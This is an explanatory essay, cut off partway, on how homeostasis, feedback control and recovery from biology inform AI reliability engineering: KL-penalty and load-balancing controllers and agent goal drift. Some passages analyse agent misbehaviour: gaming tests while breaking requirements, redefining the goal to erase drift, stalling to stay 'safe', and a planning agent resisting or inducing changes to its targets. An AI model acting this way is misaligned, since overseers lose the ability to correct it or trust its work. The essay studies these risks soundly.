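# Homeostasis, Graceful Degradation and Recovery: Ideas from Biology in AI Reliability Engineering

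## Homeostasis, graceful degradation and recovery in organisms and machines

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps a quantity such as body temperature or blood sugar within the range it needs, by correcting deviations. When injury or stress exceeds what the organism can correct, it tends to lose function gradually, and much of the damage later heals. Engineers call a gradual loss of function graceful degradation, and they use recovery to mean a return to acceptable service. All three ideas now appear in work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, sometimes as working designs and sometimes as little more than vocabulary.

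Many of these AI systems contain a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To produce sentences, the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. Large models have many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text, or scores its answers, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result.

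An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions with tools. The model's output triggers an action, such as running a program or searching a database. Software then adds the result to the model's input text, which the model uses to compute the next action. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes agents that repeat this process for thousands of steps, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

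### The three ideas in a body and in a machine

Body temperature is the standard example of homeostasis. Walter Cannon, the American physiologist who coined the word in 1926, wrote that people's temperature normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day (figures reproduced in Bechtel and Bich, 2024, *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*). A temperature that stays at 42 to 43°C is dangerous because certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. A person can survive a fall to 24°C but can't be active at that temperature. The viable range, outside which a system fails or dies, is therefore much wider than the range the body normally maintains. Its lower limit depends on whether failure means dying or being unable to move.

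The body shivers and narrows the blood vessels in its skin when it cools, and sweats when it overheats. These responses are examples of negative feedback, in which a regulator measures a quantity's deviation from its set point and acts to reduce that deviation. The set point is the value at which the regulator holds the quantity.

Training can involve a similar arrangement. A language model trained to earn higher scores for its answers may drift so far from its earlier version that its high-scoring text reads badly. One remedy is to measure the drift, as the average difference between the two versions' predictions, and subtract a penalty for it from the score. A controller raises the penalty while the drift is above a chosen target and lowers it while the drift is below. Because the penalty keeps growing for as long as the drift is too large, a constant push away from the target should leave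 no lasting error. Engineers call this integral control, which is feedback that acts on the accumulated error. The arrangement resembles the body's control of temperature, except that evolution fitted the temperature range to what proteins can stand, while engineers pick the drift target themselves, largely by trying values. If they pick a bad target, the controller will still hold the drift tightly to it.

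Graceful degradation means losing performance in proportion to damage or stress, with the most important functions going last. After moderate bleeding, vessels in the skin and gut narrow while the brain and heart keep most of their supply, so the injured person turns pale and weak well before losing consciousness. A company that answers customers' questions with a large language model can do something comparable by having software send the questions to a smaller, simpler model when the large one is overloaded or down. Customers still get answers, though worse ones. A planned way of operating with less capability after a fault is called a reduced mode. The body declines more or less continuously, whereas the service drops abruptly, and only to a mode that someone has prepared.

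Either way, the system needs spare capacity. Redundancy is having more parts than the task needs, so that some can fail; a person can live with one kidney. Degeneracy is having structurally different parts that can do the same job, as shivering muscles and narrowed skin vessels both keep the body warm. The difference matters in a common-cause failure, when one cause disables several parts at once. For example, a power cut that shuts down the main model's servers also shuts down a backup model running on them.

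A cut in the skin heals by clotting and filling with new tissue, which works but often leaves a scar. Training runs usually recover by returning to an earlier state instead. Software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else the run needs to continue, and after a crash engineers reload the last good one, which they call rollback. Rollback restores the saved state exactly, which no organism can do, but it loses the work done since the save and does not fix the cause of the failure. If a batch of corrupted data upset the training, the same batch will upset it again unless someone removes it.

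### From physiology to cybernetics and back

The French physiologist Claude Bernard developed the idea that Cannon later named homeostasis. By 1878 Bernard held that blood and the other body fluids form an internal environment, and that birds and mammals can live independently of their surroundings by keeping its conditions steady. Cannon adopted a less strict version of this idea. He formed his word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the state an organism maintains can vary somewhat. His one diagram shows blood sugar normally varying between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above that range the liver and muscles store the surplus, and below it more sugar comes out of storage. Serious symptoms appear only around 45, and sugar overflows into the kidneys only above 180. Bechtel and Bich point out that Cannon explained all this without any part that compares a measurement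 with a set point. The storage reactions run in one direction when sugar is plentiful and reverse when it is scarce.

Engineers, meanwhile, had used feedback for two thousand years. In the second century BCE Ktesibios of Alexandria used a float and a valve to keep the flow into a water clock constant. James Watt's governor later kept steam engines at a steady speed, and in 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics of governors. In 1943 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow extended the idea beyond engineering, proposing that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, whether in an animal, a person or a machine. SFI Press' *The Birth of Cybernetics* treats that generalisation as the founding of cybernetics, the science of control and communication that Wiener named in 1948.

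The link with physiology was personal. Rosenblueth had collaborated with Cannon at Harvard, according to Larry Swanson's note on *Cybernetics*, and Wiener (1948) dedicated the book to Rosenblueth. John von Neumann, another mathematician close to this circle, worked on the related problem of building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

The English psychiatrist William Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. He finished it in 1948 at Barnwood House, a mental hospital on the outskirts of Gloucester. TIME's *Science* column said it looked like four storage batteries set in a square, and reported that Ashby considered it the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed. Each of its four units carried a pivoted magnet and sent the other three a current proportional to the magnet's distance from centre, so pushing one magnet moved them all (British Library,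 2016). Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either swung back to the centre or moved away from it at increasing speed.

When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from centre, a switch in its unit began stepping through 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four such switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches stopped stepping once the magnets stayed within that limit, so the machine kept whatever combination was stable. Ordinary feedback corrected small disturbances, and when that failed, the slower switching process changed how the feedback worked.

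Ashby tested this by reversing a connection in a single unit, so that its feedback amplified deviations. The first new setting brought the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth held. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The machine became unstable, switched to new settings, and settled. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the constraint. A system that recovers this way adapts to the damage, so removing the damage disturbs it again. The search was also blind, and each trial began with a magnet far out of range. This does little harm to a magnet, but an aircraft in flight could not safely find the right settings this way.

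Concepts then travelled from engineering back into biology. In 1965 the physiologist Harold Hammel described temperature regulation with a thermostat's equation:

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

Here R is the body's regulated metabolic level, R₀ its resting level, T_h the measured temperature in the brain, T_set the set point and α a constant that fixes the strength of the response. For heat production, α has to be negative so that a temperature below the set point raises the output. Hammel placed the comparison in a region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. By the 1980s a leading textbook taught that essentially all the body's control mechanisms work by negative feedback. Bechtel and Bich argue that this narrowed Cannon's idea, and the evidence they collect supports them. Fever raises the temperature that the body defends. Body temperature also follows a daily rhythm, changing ahead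 of events rather than in response to an error. Some physiologists, including Andrej Romanovsky, deny that any part of the brain compares temperature with a stored set point. An engineer who takes homeostasis from a physiology textbook may therefore be borrowing an idea that physiology took from engineering.

IBM borrowed from biology explicitly and for commercial ends. On 8 March 2001 its director of research, Paul Horn, told the National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in computing, and he proposed "autonomic computing" as a solution. Two years later, Ganek and Corbi explained the analogy in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*. The autonomic nervous system frees the conscious brain from managing vital low-level functions, and self-managing computers would do the same for their administrators. They cited estimates that companies spent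 a third to a half of their computing budgets on preventing or recovering from crashes, and that operators' errors caused about 40% of outages. IBM had a commercial interest in such figures, but the problem they described was real.

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes how a self-healing system might handle a faulty upgrade. In its example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic program then examines log files and the dependencies between modules, infers which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the bug. More generally, each component would have a manager program that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it.

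### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which have different remedies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the definitions the field still uses. A failure is incorrect service that a user can observe, an error is the incorrect internal state that may lead to it, and a fault is the cause of the error.

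Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a clerk enters a price of 9,000 yen in a table of dollar prices. This is a fault, and it lies dormant until the agent looks up the item. The agent's working text then contains a price of $9,000, which is an error. If the customer only wanted to know whether the item was in stock, the error has no effect outside the agent, as is the case with many errors. If the agent pays out $9,000, the service has failed. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names the steps in this process activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation, in which one system's failure becomes a fault in the next, which here would be the shop's accounts. A check on unusually large refunds would prevent the failure without removing the fault.

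Two of these definitions are hard to apply to language models. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the cause was. That is easy with a mistyped price, but when a model gives a wrong answer because of how billions of weights interact, there may be no single part to identify as the fault. Their definition of failure also includes cases where a system meets an inadequate specification, and an agent's specification is often a paragraph of ordinary English.

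Two kinds of experiment can reveal weak points before users encounter them. Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds, as Ashby did by reversing connections. Ablation means removing or disabling one part to learn what it contributes.

Robustness also differs from resilience. A robust system resists a disturbance, like a spring that returns to its shape when the load comes off, while a resilient system takes damage and recovers from it. Robertson and Bond (2025), in *Technological and Biological Systems' Resilience*, stress this distinction because, over a long enough time, some part of any system will meet a disturbance too large for it to resist. Spare parts therefore only delay failure unless something can replace the parts that have failed. The body can close a minor cut without outside help, but the Voyager spacecraft has no means of repairing its main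 antenna, so damage that would be simple to fix on Earth would be permanent.

Their claim that biological resilience is orders of magnitude higher than that of technology rests on an unfair comparison. They compare human society, which has lasted tens of millennia while its members died, with technological systems that seldom last more than a few decades. A single human body also lasts a few decades. Their narrower point, that machines mostly rely on people for repair, still holds. Whether this is a weakness depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues note that repair by an outside technician becomes fault tolerance once the system includes the technician.

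### How much the engineers borrow

A biological word in the title of an engineering paper is a poor guide to the paper's content. Readers can learn more by asking what would change in the design if the biology were removed.

Engineers sometimes borrow only a name from biology. Kephart and Chess liken software that tunes its own parameters to muscles that grow stronger with exercise, but their proposal doesn't depend on how muscles grow. "Self-healing" is mostly a borrowed name too, since reading log files and installing a patch serves the same purpose as closing a wound but involves none of the same steps.

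In other cases the designer takes a general principle from biology. The homeostat has no cells or hormones, but it does in outline what Ashby thought a nervous system does. When an important quantity leaves its bounds, it switches to new connections until the quantity comes back. Wang and colleagues also use a general principle. They define homeostasis as keeping a system's state x(t) inside a viability region Ω at all times, which is closer to Cannon's ranges than to a thermostat's set point, and they propose that an agent should hold to its goal in the same way. Such principles can be a good source of designs, but success in animals is weak evidence that a principle will work in a given machine, since the parts, the disturbances and the speeds all differ.

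The strongest form of borrowing copies the mechanism itself, including the steps by which the organism does the job. Some fault detectors, for example, generate random patterns and discard those that match normal behaviour, much as the body discards immune cells that react to its own tissue. Biological findings can then bear directly on the design, and mistakes about the biology can matter too. Hammel borrowed a mechanism in the opposite direction, from engineering to biology, when he described a thermostat in the brain, and Romanovsky objects that the part that would do the comparing is missing.

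Imitating biology more closely does not necessarily make a better machine. Rollback, which restores a system to a saved earlier state, has no counterpart in the body. Where a clean checkpoint exists, few engineers would choose an imperfect repair, like a scar, over restoring it.

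## Keeping a quantity within range by feedback

To build a regulator, an engineer has to choose a quantity to hold, the range it must stay in, a sensor, a corrective action and a gain, which is the amount of correction per unit of error. Suppose a company answers customers' questions with a language model and wants to keep waiting times short. If customers give up after ten seconds, the viable range ends there, and a set point of three seconds leaves some margin. Timestamps on the requests are the sensor, and starting or stopping servers is the corrective action. The gain is the number of servers the regulator starts for each second of excess waiting.

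These choices depend on one another. A set point close to the edge of the range needs a fast sensor, and changing the gain won't help if demand requires fifty servers and the company has forty. The gain is usually the easiest to change later, and much of the mathematics of feedback concerns how large it can safely be.

### A worked example

An incubator stands in a hot room. With its cooler off, it would sit 10 degrees above its set point. Let y be its temperature relative to the set point, d the effect of the room and u the effect of the cooler:

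y = u + d, with d = 10

Proportional control makes the correction a fixed multiple of the current error. With a gain of 4, u = −4y. Substituting gives y = −4y + 10, so y = 2. The cooler removes 8 of the 10 degrees, and the incubator stays 2 degrees too warm. It can't reach the set point, because at y = 0 the cooler would switch off and the temperature would climb again. In general a gain of K leaves an error of 10/(1 + K), which shrinks as the gain grows but never reaches zero.

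Integral control adjusts the previous correction instead of computing a new one from scratch. With a gain of 0.5:

u(t+1) = u(t) − 0.5 y(t)

The room's effect is constant, so y changes by the same amount as u, and each error is half the one before. u approaches −10, the only value at which the error is zero and u stops changing. The accumulated correction therefore settles at the amount of cooling the room requires, even though the regulator was never given the room's temperature.

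A larger gain can work faster. At 1.2, each error is −0.2 times the last, so the temperature overshoots slightly and then settles. But suppose the readings arrive one step late, so that the regulator corrects the previous error rather than the current one:

y(t+1) = y(t) − 1.2 y(t−1)

If the incubator was at its set point until the disturbance began at step 0, the errors are as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
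|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5, prompt reading | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Gain 1.2, prompt reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gain 1.2, reading one step late | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

By step 9 the late regulator has reached −25.5. It keeps cooling after the incubator has passed its set point because its reading is out of date, and each swing is larger than the last. With prompt readings, this integral regulator settles at any gain between 0 and 2. With readings one step late, the gain has to stay below 1, so 0.5 still works.

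The same delay affects proportional control more. The error of 2 degrees assumed that the cooler responded instantly. If it responds to the previous step's reading, a gain of 4 produces successive errors of 10, −30 and 130 degrees. For the error to settle, the gain has to be below 1, which leaves an error of more than 5 degrees.

### Integral feedback in a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses integral feedback to find food. It swims in straight runs broken by tumbles that turn it in random directions. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, the cell tumbles less often and so keeps going the same way. After some minutes it tumbles at its old rate again, even if the concentration stays high. This return, called adaptation, leaves the cell sensitive to the next rise.

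Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism. The cell's receptors are either active or inactive, and active ones promote tumbling. The attractant quickly lowers the overall activity, A. The cell can raise it again by attaching methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors. One enzyme adds tags at a constant rate. Another removes them, but only from active receptors. In the simplest version of the model, the amount of tagged receptor, E_m, changes at the rate

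dE_m/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K_b + A)

where V_R and V_B are the top speeds of the adding and removing enzymes, and K_b is the activity at which removal runs at half its top speed. When the attractant lowers A, removal slows while addition continues, so tags build up until the activity has recovered. Addition and removal balance when

A = K_b V_R / (V_B − V_R)

The attractant's concentration doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity returns to the same level whatever the concentration. The tags accumulate for as long as the activity is too low, as u does in the incubator. The set point is the activity at which the two enzymes work equally fast. Nothing in the cell stores this value or compares a measurement with it, so a body can regulate a quantity precisely without the comparator that Hammel placed in the brain.

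Barkai and Leibler then simulated thousands of altered versions of the network. When they randomly doubled or halved every parameter, more than 80% of the versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time and resting activity varied much more. In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues found the same pattern in living bacteria when they varied the protein concentrations.

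*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) identified the mechanism as integral control and argued that any system that adapts perfectly and robustly must contain some form of it. This result applies only to perfect adaptation, which may be extremely rare according to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*. A cell may do well enough with near-perfect adaptation. The guarantee also assumes a constant input, but *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a swimming cell changes its own input whenever it turns.

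An integral feedback loop guarantees only the value a quantity settles at under a steady disturbance, not how long it takes to get there.

### Holding a model near its starting point

The drift penalty in language-model training works in much the same way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models at OpenAI to write text that people preferred. For each piece of text, the training reward was

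R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is a score from a second model trained to predict human preferences, π is the probability that the model in training gives the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's own text is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how much drift costs.

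With a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β as training went on:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

When the drift is at least 20% above target, β rises by 2% per update, doubling after 35 updates. The limit on e keeps one odd reading from moving β very far.

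This is integral control in the sense used above. Each update adds roughly 0.1e to the logarithm of β, so that logarithm is a running total of past errors. Ziegler and colleagues call it a "log-space proportional controller", referring to the size of each change, which is proportional to the error within the limits.

Choosing the target involves a trade-off. When Ziegler and colleagues allowed more drift, the model earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text. Even a fixed penalty needs tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that human ratings were best with a penalty coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 or 2.

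Researchers still use regulators of this kind, often in more elaborate forms. *Pixelis* (2026), which describes a system that reasons about images, uses a PID controller, the standard type in industry, to keep the KL divergence between 0.10 and 0.20. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative; the derivative term responds to the change in the error since the last reading. β already accumulates errors because it carries over from one update to the next, so the integral term accumulates them a second time, which makes overshoot more likely. The design limits this by capping the accumulated error.

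Other groups have applied the method to different quantities. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional and integral terms to hold a model's entropy at a target during training. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses proportional, integral and derivative terms to adjust a model's internal values. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the training signal comes from a pair of other models and its scale is unknown in advance, so no single penalty coefficient suits every case. Its controller raises or lowers the coefficient according to the sign of the signal instead of steering towards a chosen KL value.

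### Balancing load among experts

Many large language models contain layers divided into parallel subnetworks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, which is a word or part of one, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more, while other experts hardly train. Engineers usually addressed this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven loads, to the training objective. But this penalty also pushes the weights away from values that would predict text better.

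Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, used feedback instead. They add a bias b_i to each expert's score when the router selects experts, and update it after every batch of training text:

b_i ← b_i + 0.001 × sign(average load − load of expert i)

An overloaded expert's bias falls by 0.001 and an underloaded expert's rises by 0.001. In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert exceeded its fair share by 4% on average, compared with 72% under an auxiliary loss, and the model's predictions were slightly better. A step of 0.0001 corrected imbalances too slowly early in training, while 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later. The load reading is always one batch old because routing based on loads from the current text could leak information about later words into the predictions of earlier ones.

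DeepSeek, the Chinese company where several of these researchers worked, adopted the rule for its V3 model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The 1.6-trillion-parameter model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses it. Both models also use a small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence of text.

Neither Ziegler's group nor Wang, Gao and colleagues appeal to biology when they present their rules. The resemblance to the bacterium comes from shared mathematics, not imitation. Researchers who re-examined the load-balancing rule in 2026 also turned to control theory.

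In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) point out that DeepSeek's rule integrates only the sign of the error, so an expert with 1% too many tokens gets the same correction as one with five times its share. They made the correction proportional to the relative error. To test this, they trained a model with 64 experts per layer and switched its training data from books to code halfway through. By the end, the busiest expert's excess load was 608% without balancing, 127% with an auxiliary loss, 80% with DeepSeek's rule and 40% with theirs.

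They also tried proportional control alone, which left an excess of 286% at the best gain they tested. At ten times that gain, the balance was nearly as bad as with no regulator, and about 95% of the changes in the biases reversed the previous change. The incubator with a delayed proportional controller fails in the same way.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, studied a harder case at Alibaba, with each token going to only 3 of 768 experts. Under DeepSeek's rule, one expert briefly received more than 200 times its fair share. Jin and colleagues' controller scales each step with the error and adds a derivative term that acts only when an imbalance is growing. It cut the worst overload by more than half compared with the best existing method. Hou and Yurtsever found that adding derivative terms to an integral controller made balance worse. The results are compatible because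 Hou and Yurtsever's terms responded to every change in the load, including random fluctuation and changes that brought the load closer to its target.

The fixed-step rule has failed elsewhere. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that it drastically increased load imbalance as the number of experts grew. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) switched to error-scaled steps and a cap on the biases after fixed steps failed to keep the load even. Together, these papers make a fairly good case for scaling the correction with the error, at least when there are many experts. It is less clear whether this improves the finished model. Wang, Gao and colleagues tried scaling the correction in 2024 and found slightly better balance but no better predictions.

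### A fast loop and a slow loop

Each of these regulators uses a fixed method of correction. Ashby's homeostat also had a slow loop, a switching process that took over when ordinary feedback failed. He called this two-level design ultrastability. The slow loop has to wait long enough to test each new arrangement, or it will discard good ones before they take effect.

Ashby also described a limit on what any regulator can achieve, the law of requisite variety. If variety is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, then

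V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

Suppose a system can suffer eight kinds of fault and its regulator has two possible responses. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the regulator can reduce the eight possible outcomes to four at best. The law assumes that a single response can't turn different disturbances into the same outcome, but in software it often can. Restarting a program, for example, clears many unrelated faults. Counting possible faults therefore overstates how many responses a system needs.

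Wang and colleagues, in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply both ideas to agents built on language models and call the result Agent Cybernetics. Their version of the law requires that an agent can represent the differences between situations that call for different actions, and that it has those actions available. This is a sensible design check, but engineers can't use the inequality to certify an agent, because nobody can count the states of something as open-ended as the web.

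The two loops address what Wang and colleagues call goal drift. As an agent works, tool results, error messages and abandoned plans accumulate in its input text, and the original instruction becomes a smaller part of it. A coding agent may then make the current test pass while breaking something the user asked for. A language model can also start treating a bounded target as unbounded. In the fast loop, software puts the original specification back into the text every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of what is complete, pending and failing. If the same requirements keep failing over several checks, the slow loop reformulates the goal, breaks it into new parts or asks a person.

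Unlike the slow loop in Ashby's homeostat, which left the limit on the magnets fixed, the slow loop in Agent Cybernetics can move the limit by changing what counts as being on task. An agent could then eliminate its drift by redefining the task as whatever it was already doing. Asking a person guards against this only if the person checks the new goal against the original instruction. A more cautious design would let the slow loop change the agent's methods freely and leave changes of goal to people.

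Wang and colleagues present Agent Cybernetics as a position with a research agenda, and the interval of 20 to 50 steps is a recommendation, not an experimental finding. Zhong and Zhu (2026) come closest to a test in *AI Harness*, where they study the software between an agent's model and its tools. They cite Cannon and Ashby and treat this software as a regulator that accepts, changes or blocks each action the model proposes.

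Zhong and Zhu prove that when this software can't distinguish between two situations, it can guarantee safety only if some single intervention is safe in both. In controlled tests with language models, the failures their theory predicted appeared when they removed the software's information about the state of the system, removed its check on whether an action had worked, or restricted the interventions open to it. This supports the idea behind requisite variety, that a regulator must be able to make the relevant distinctions and take the relevant actions. The results provide little evidence about goal drift. A direct test would run the same agent on long tasks with neither loop, with the fast loop alone and with both, and count how often the agent drifted and how often the slow loop replaced a correct goal.

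### How regulators fail

A regulator can work perfectly and still control the wrong variable. People's urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide rather than oxygen, and normally one rises as the other falls. A diver who breathes hard before going under lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood without storing much extra oxygen, and may black out before feeling any urge to breathe.

Expert load has a similar weakness. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that balancing load across experts does not necessarily balance it across the machines that run them. When several experts share a machine, its speed depends only on their total load. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, therefore had separate terms for balancing load across experts, load across machines, and communication between machines.

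Balancing the load can also make a model forget what it has learned. When Hou and Yurtsever trained an existing model further on computer code, their regulator and DeepSeek's both kept the load far more even than an auxiliary loss did, but the model forgot more of its earlier training. After a warm-up on older data, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ended at 48% with either regulator and 51% with the auxiliary loss. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the biases push new material onto experts specialised in older subjects, overwriting what those experts had learned. Regulating safety alone is the equivalent mistake with agents because, as Zhong and Zhu observe, an agent can stay safe indefinitely by stalling.

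A corrupted sensor is especially harmful under integral control, because the loop removes any error the sensor reports. If the incubator's thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the regulator brings the measured error to zero and holds the real temperature 3 degrees too low. If the thermometer sticks at 1 degree above the target, a regulator with a gain of 0.5 keeps adding half a degree of cooling at every step. A cap on the accumulated correction limits the damage, but it also limits the largest real disturbance the regulator can cancel.

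Random noise is easier to handle because positive and negative errors cancel as they accumulate. In Hou and Yurtsever's model, a typical expert's load varied by about 300 tokens from batch to batch around a fair share of 4,096, five times the variation that random token assignment would produce. The integral controller averaged most of this out. Sometimes the sensor works but the agent ignores it. Wang and colleagues describe agents that receive an error message and carry on with the plan that caused it.

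Smoothing the readings reduces noise but adds delay. When Jin and colleagues smoothed the updates of another load-balancing method, the biases fluctuated less, but the loads took longer to correct. An engineer can lower the gain to keep a delayed loop stable, but then real disturbances last longer. Every feedback design involves this kind of trade-off to some degree.

Two regulators can also work against each other without disturbing the temperature. Suppose a second integral regulator, controlling a heater, is set to hold the incubator 1 degree above the cooler's set point, and both have a gain of 0.5. The temperature settles halfway between the two set points. Each regulator then measures a constant error of half a degree, so the cooling and the heating both grow by a quarter of a degree at every step. The temperature stays steady until the heater or the cooler reaches its limit, so the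 thermometer doesn't reveal the conflict before then.

This kind of conflict can occur in training, where the reward and the drift penalty act on the same weights. In experiments from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through training with an adaptive KL penalty because the model had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without the controller, the reward ended higher but the drift was much larger.

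The simplest fix for the incubator is to give its regulators a temperature range instead of a single set point. The heater then runs only below one temperature and the cooler only above a higher one, so both stay off in between.

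## Giving an agent goals that can be overshot

An incubator can miss its set point by being too hot or too cold, but many goals that engineers give AI agents can be missed only by falling short. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If the reward counts sales or points in a game, more is always better, and the goal sets no level at which the program should stop.

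Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, thinks this is a poor model of what living things need. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), he argues that most biological goals, perhaps all, have a right amount. Someone who eats far too much harms their own nutrition, even if they neglect no other need. He would therefore give an agent several goals, each with a set point, and penalise it for falling short of or exceeding any of them. This is stricter than telling an agent to stop once it has enough, because that instruction gives it no reason to avoid an excess that builds up after it stops.

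In a well-known thought experiment, an agent told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Pihlakas expects an agent with a set point of 100 paperclips to make about 100 and then stop. It would gain little by going to extremes for one goal, because its other goals would suffer. He also expects it to accept correction or shutdown more readily, because its designers assume that people will change the set points.

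That last benefit doesn't follow from having set points. An agent that plans ahead and judges the future by its present target of 100 would count a change to 50 as a loss and have a reason to prevent it. If it instead judges the future by whatever target applies at the time, it has a reason to get its target changed to one that is easy to hit. A thermostat does neither only because it doesn't plan. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor induce them, and that the details still need work.

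### Ways of combining two goals

How an agent trades one goal against another depends on the formula that combines them. In the table, the agent has 10 units of a resource to split between two goals, except in the last row, where it has 20. It gives x units to the first goal and y to the second.

| Split | x + y | ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | −(x − 5)² − (y − 5)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 2.40 | −50 |
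| 7 and 3 | 10 | 3.47 | −8 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 3.58 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 4.80 | −50 |

The plain sum is the same however the agent splits 10 units between the two goals. If the first goal is worth even 1% more per unit, the sum is highest when that goal gets everything. Giving everything to one goal is wrong for food and water, since no amount of food makes up for having nothing to drink.

An even split scores best under the logarithm because the logarithm is concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Here the first unit given to a goal adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10. An even split also scores best under the squared penalty around a target of 5. With 20 units available, however, the logarithms have the highest total when the agent uses all 20, whereas the penalty is zero when it uses only 10, 5 for each goal. Pihlakas would use bounded goals, which have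 a target, for needs such as food, and diminishing returns for things like money, which an agent can usefully collect in advance.

His formula for the bounded goals is

reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where the weight wᵢ sets how much goal i matters. Squaring makes the largest error the most urgent, which is usually what a designer wants. It works badly when one goal is almost out of reach. With equal weights, reducing an error from 100 to 99 improves the reward by 199, while reducing another from 5 to 4 improves it by only 9. An agent that can make slow progress on a nearly hopeless goal may therefore neglect everything else. Pihlakas recognises the problem and says that some goals will need abandoning, as in medical triage, but he gives no rule for choosing them.

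An agent that always attended to the worse of hunger and thirst could spend most of its time walking between food and water, and end up with too little of both. Also, because every penalty is finite, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Pihlakas therefore considers giving absolute priority to a goal such as not killing people instead. But the agent might then accept enormous losses on its lower goals for a tiny improvement in the top one.

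### Language models with one target and with two

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue goals of this kind when a prompt describes them. It ran two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four tasks, with 10 trials of 100 steps on each task.

Two of the tasks required the model to hold either one quantity or two near a target. At each step the model read the current state and its rewards, then replied with the amount it would consume. The state changed by a simple rule:

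new value = old value + amount consumed + random change

In the version with two variables, each had a target of 100, and the random changes in the published excerpts ranged from −7 to 5. The reward for each variable followed an inverted U, with no penalty within a band around the target and a penalty on either side of the band. The model couldn't consume a negative amount, so after an overshoot it could only wait for random changes to bring the value down. Supplies were unlimited and the variables were independent. A program could do well by consuming the shortfall whenever a value was below 100 and consuming nothing otherwise.

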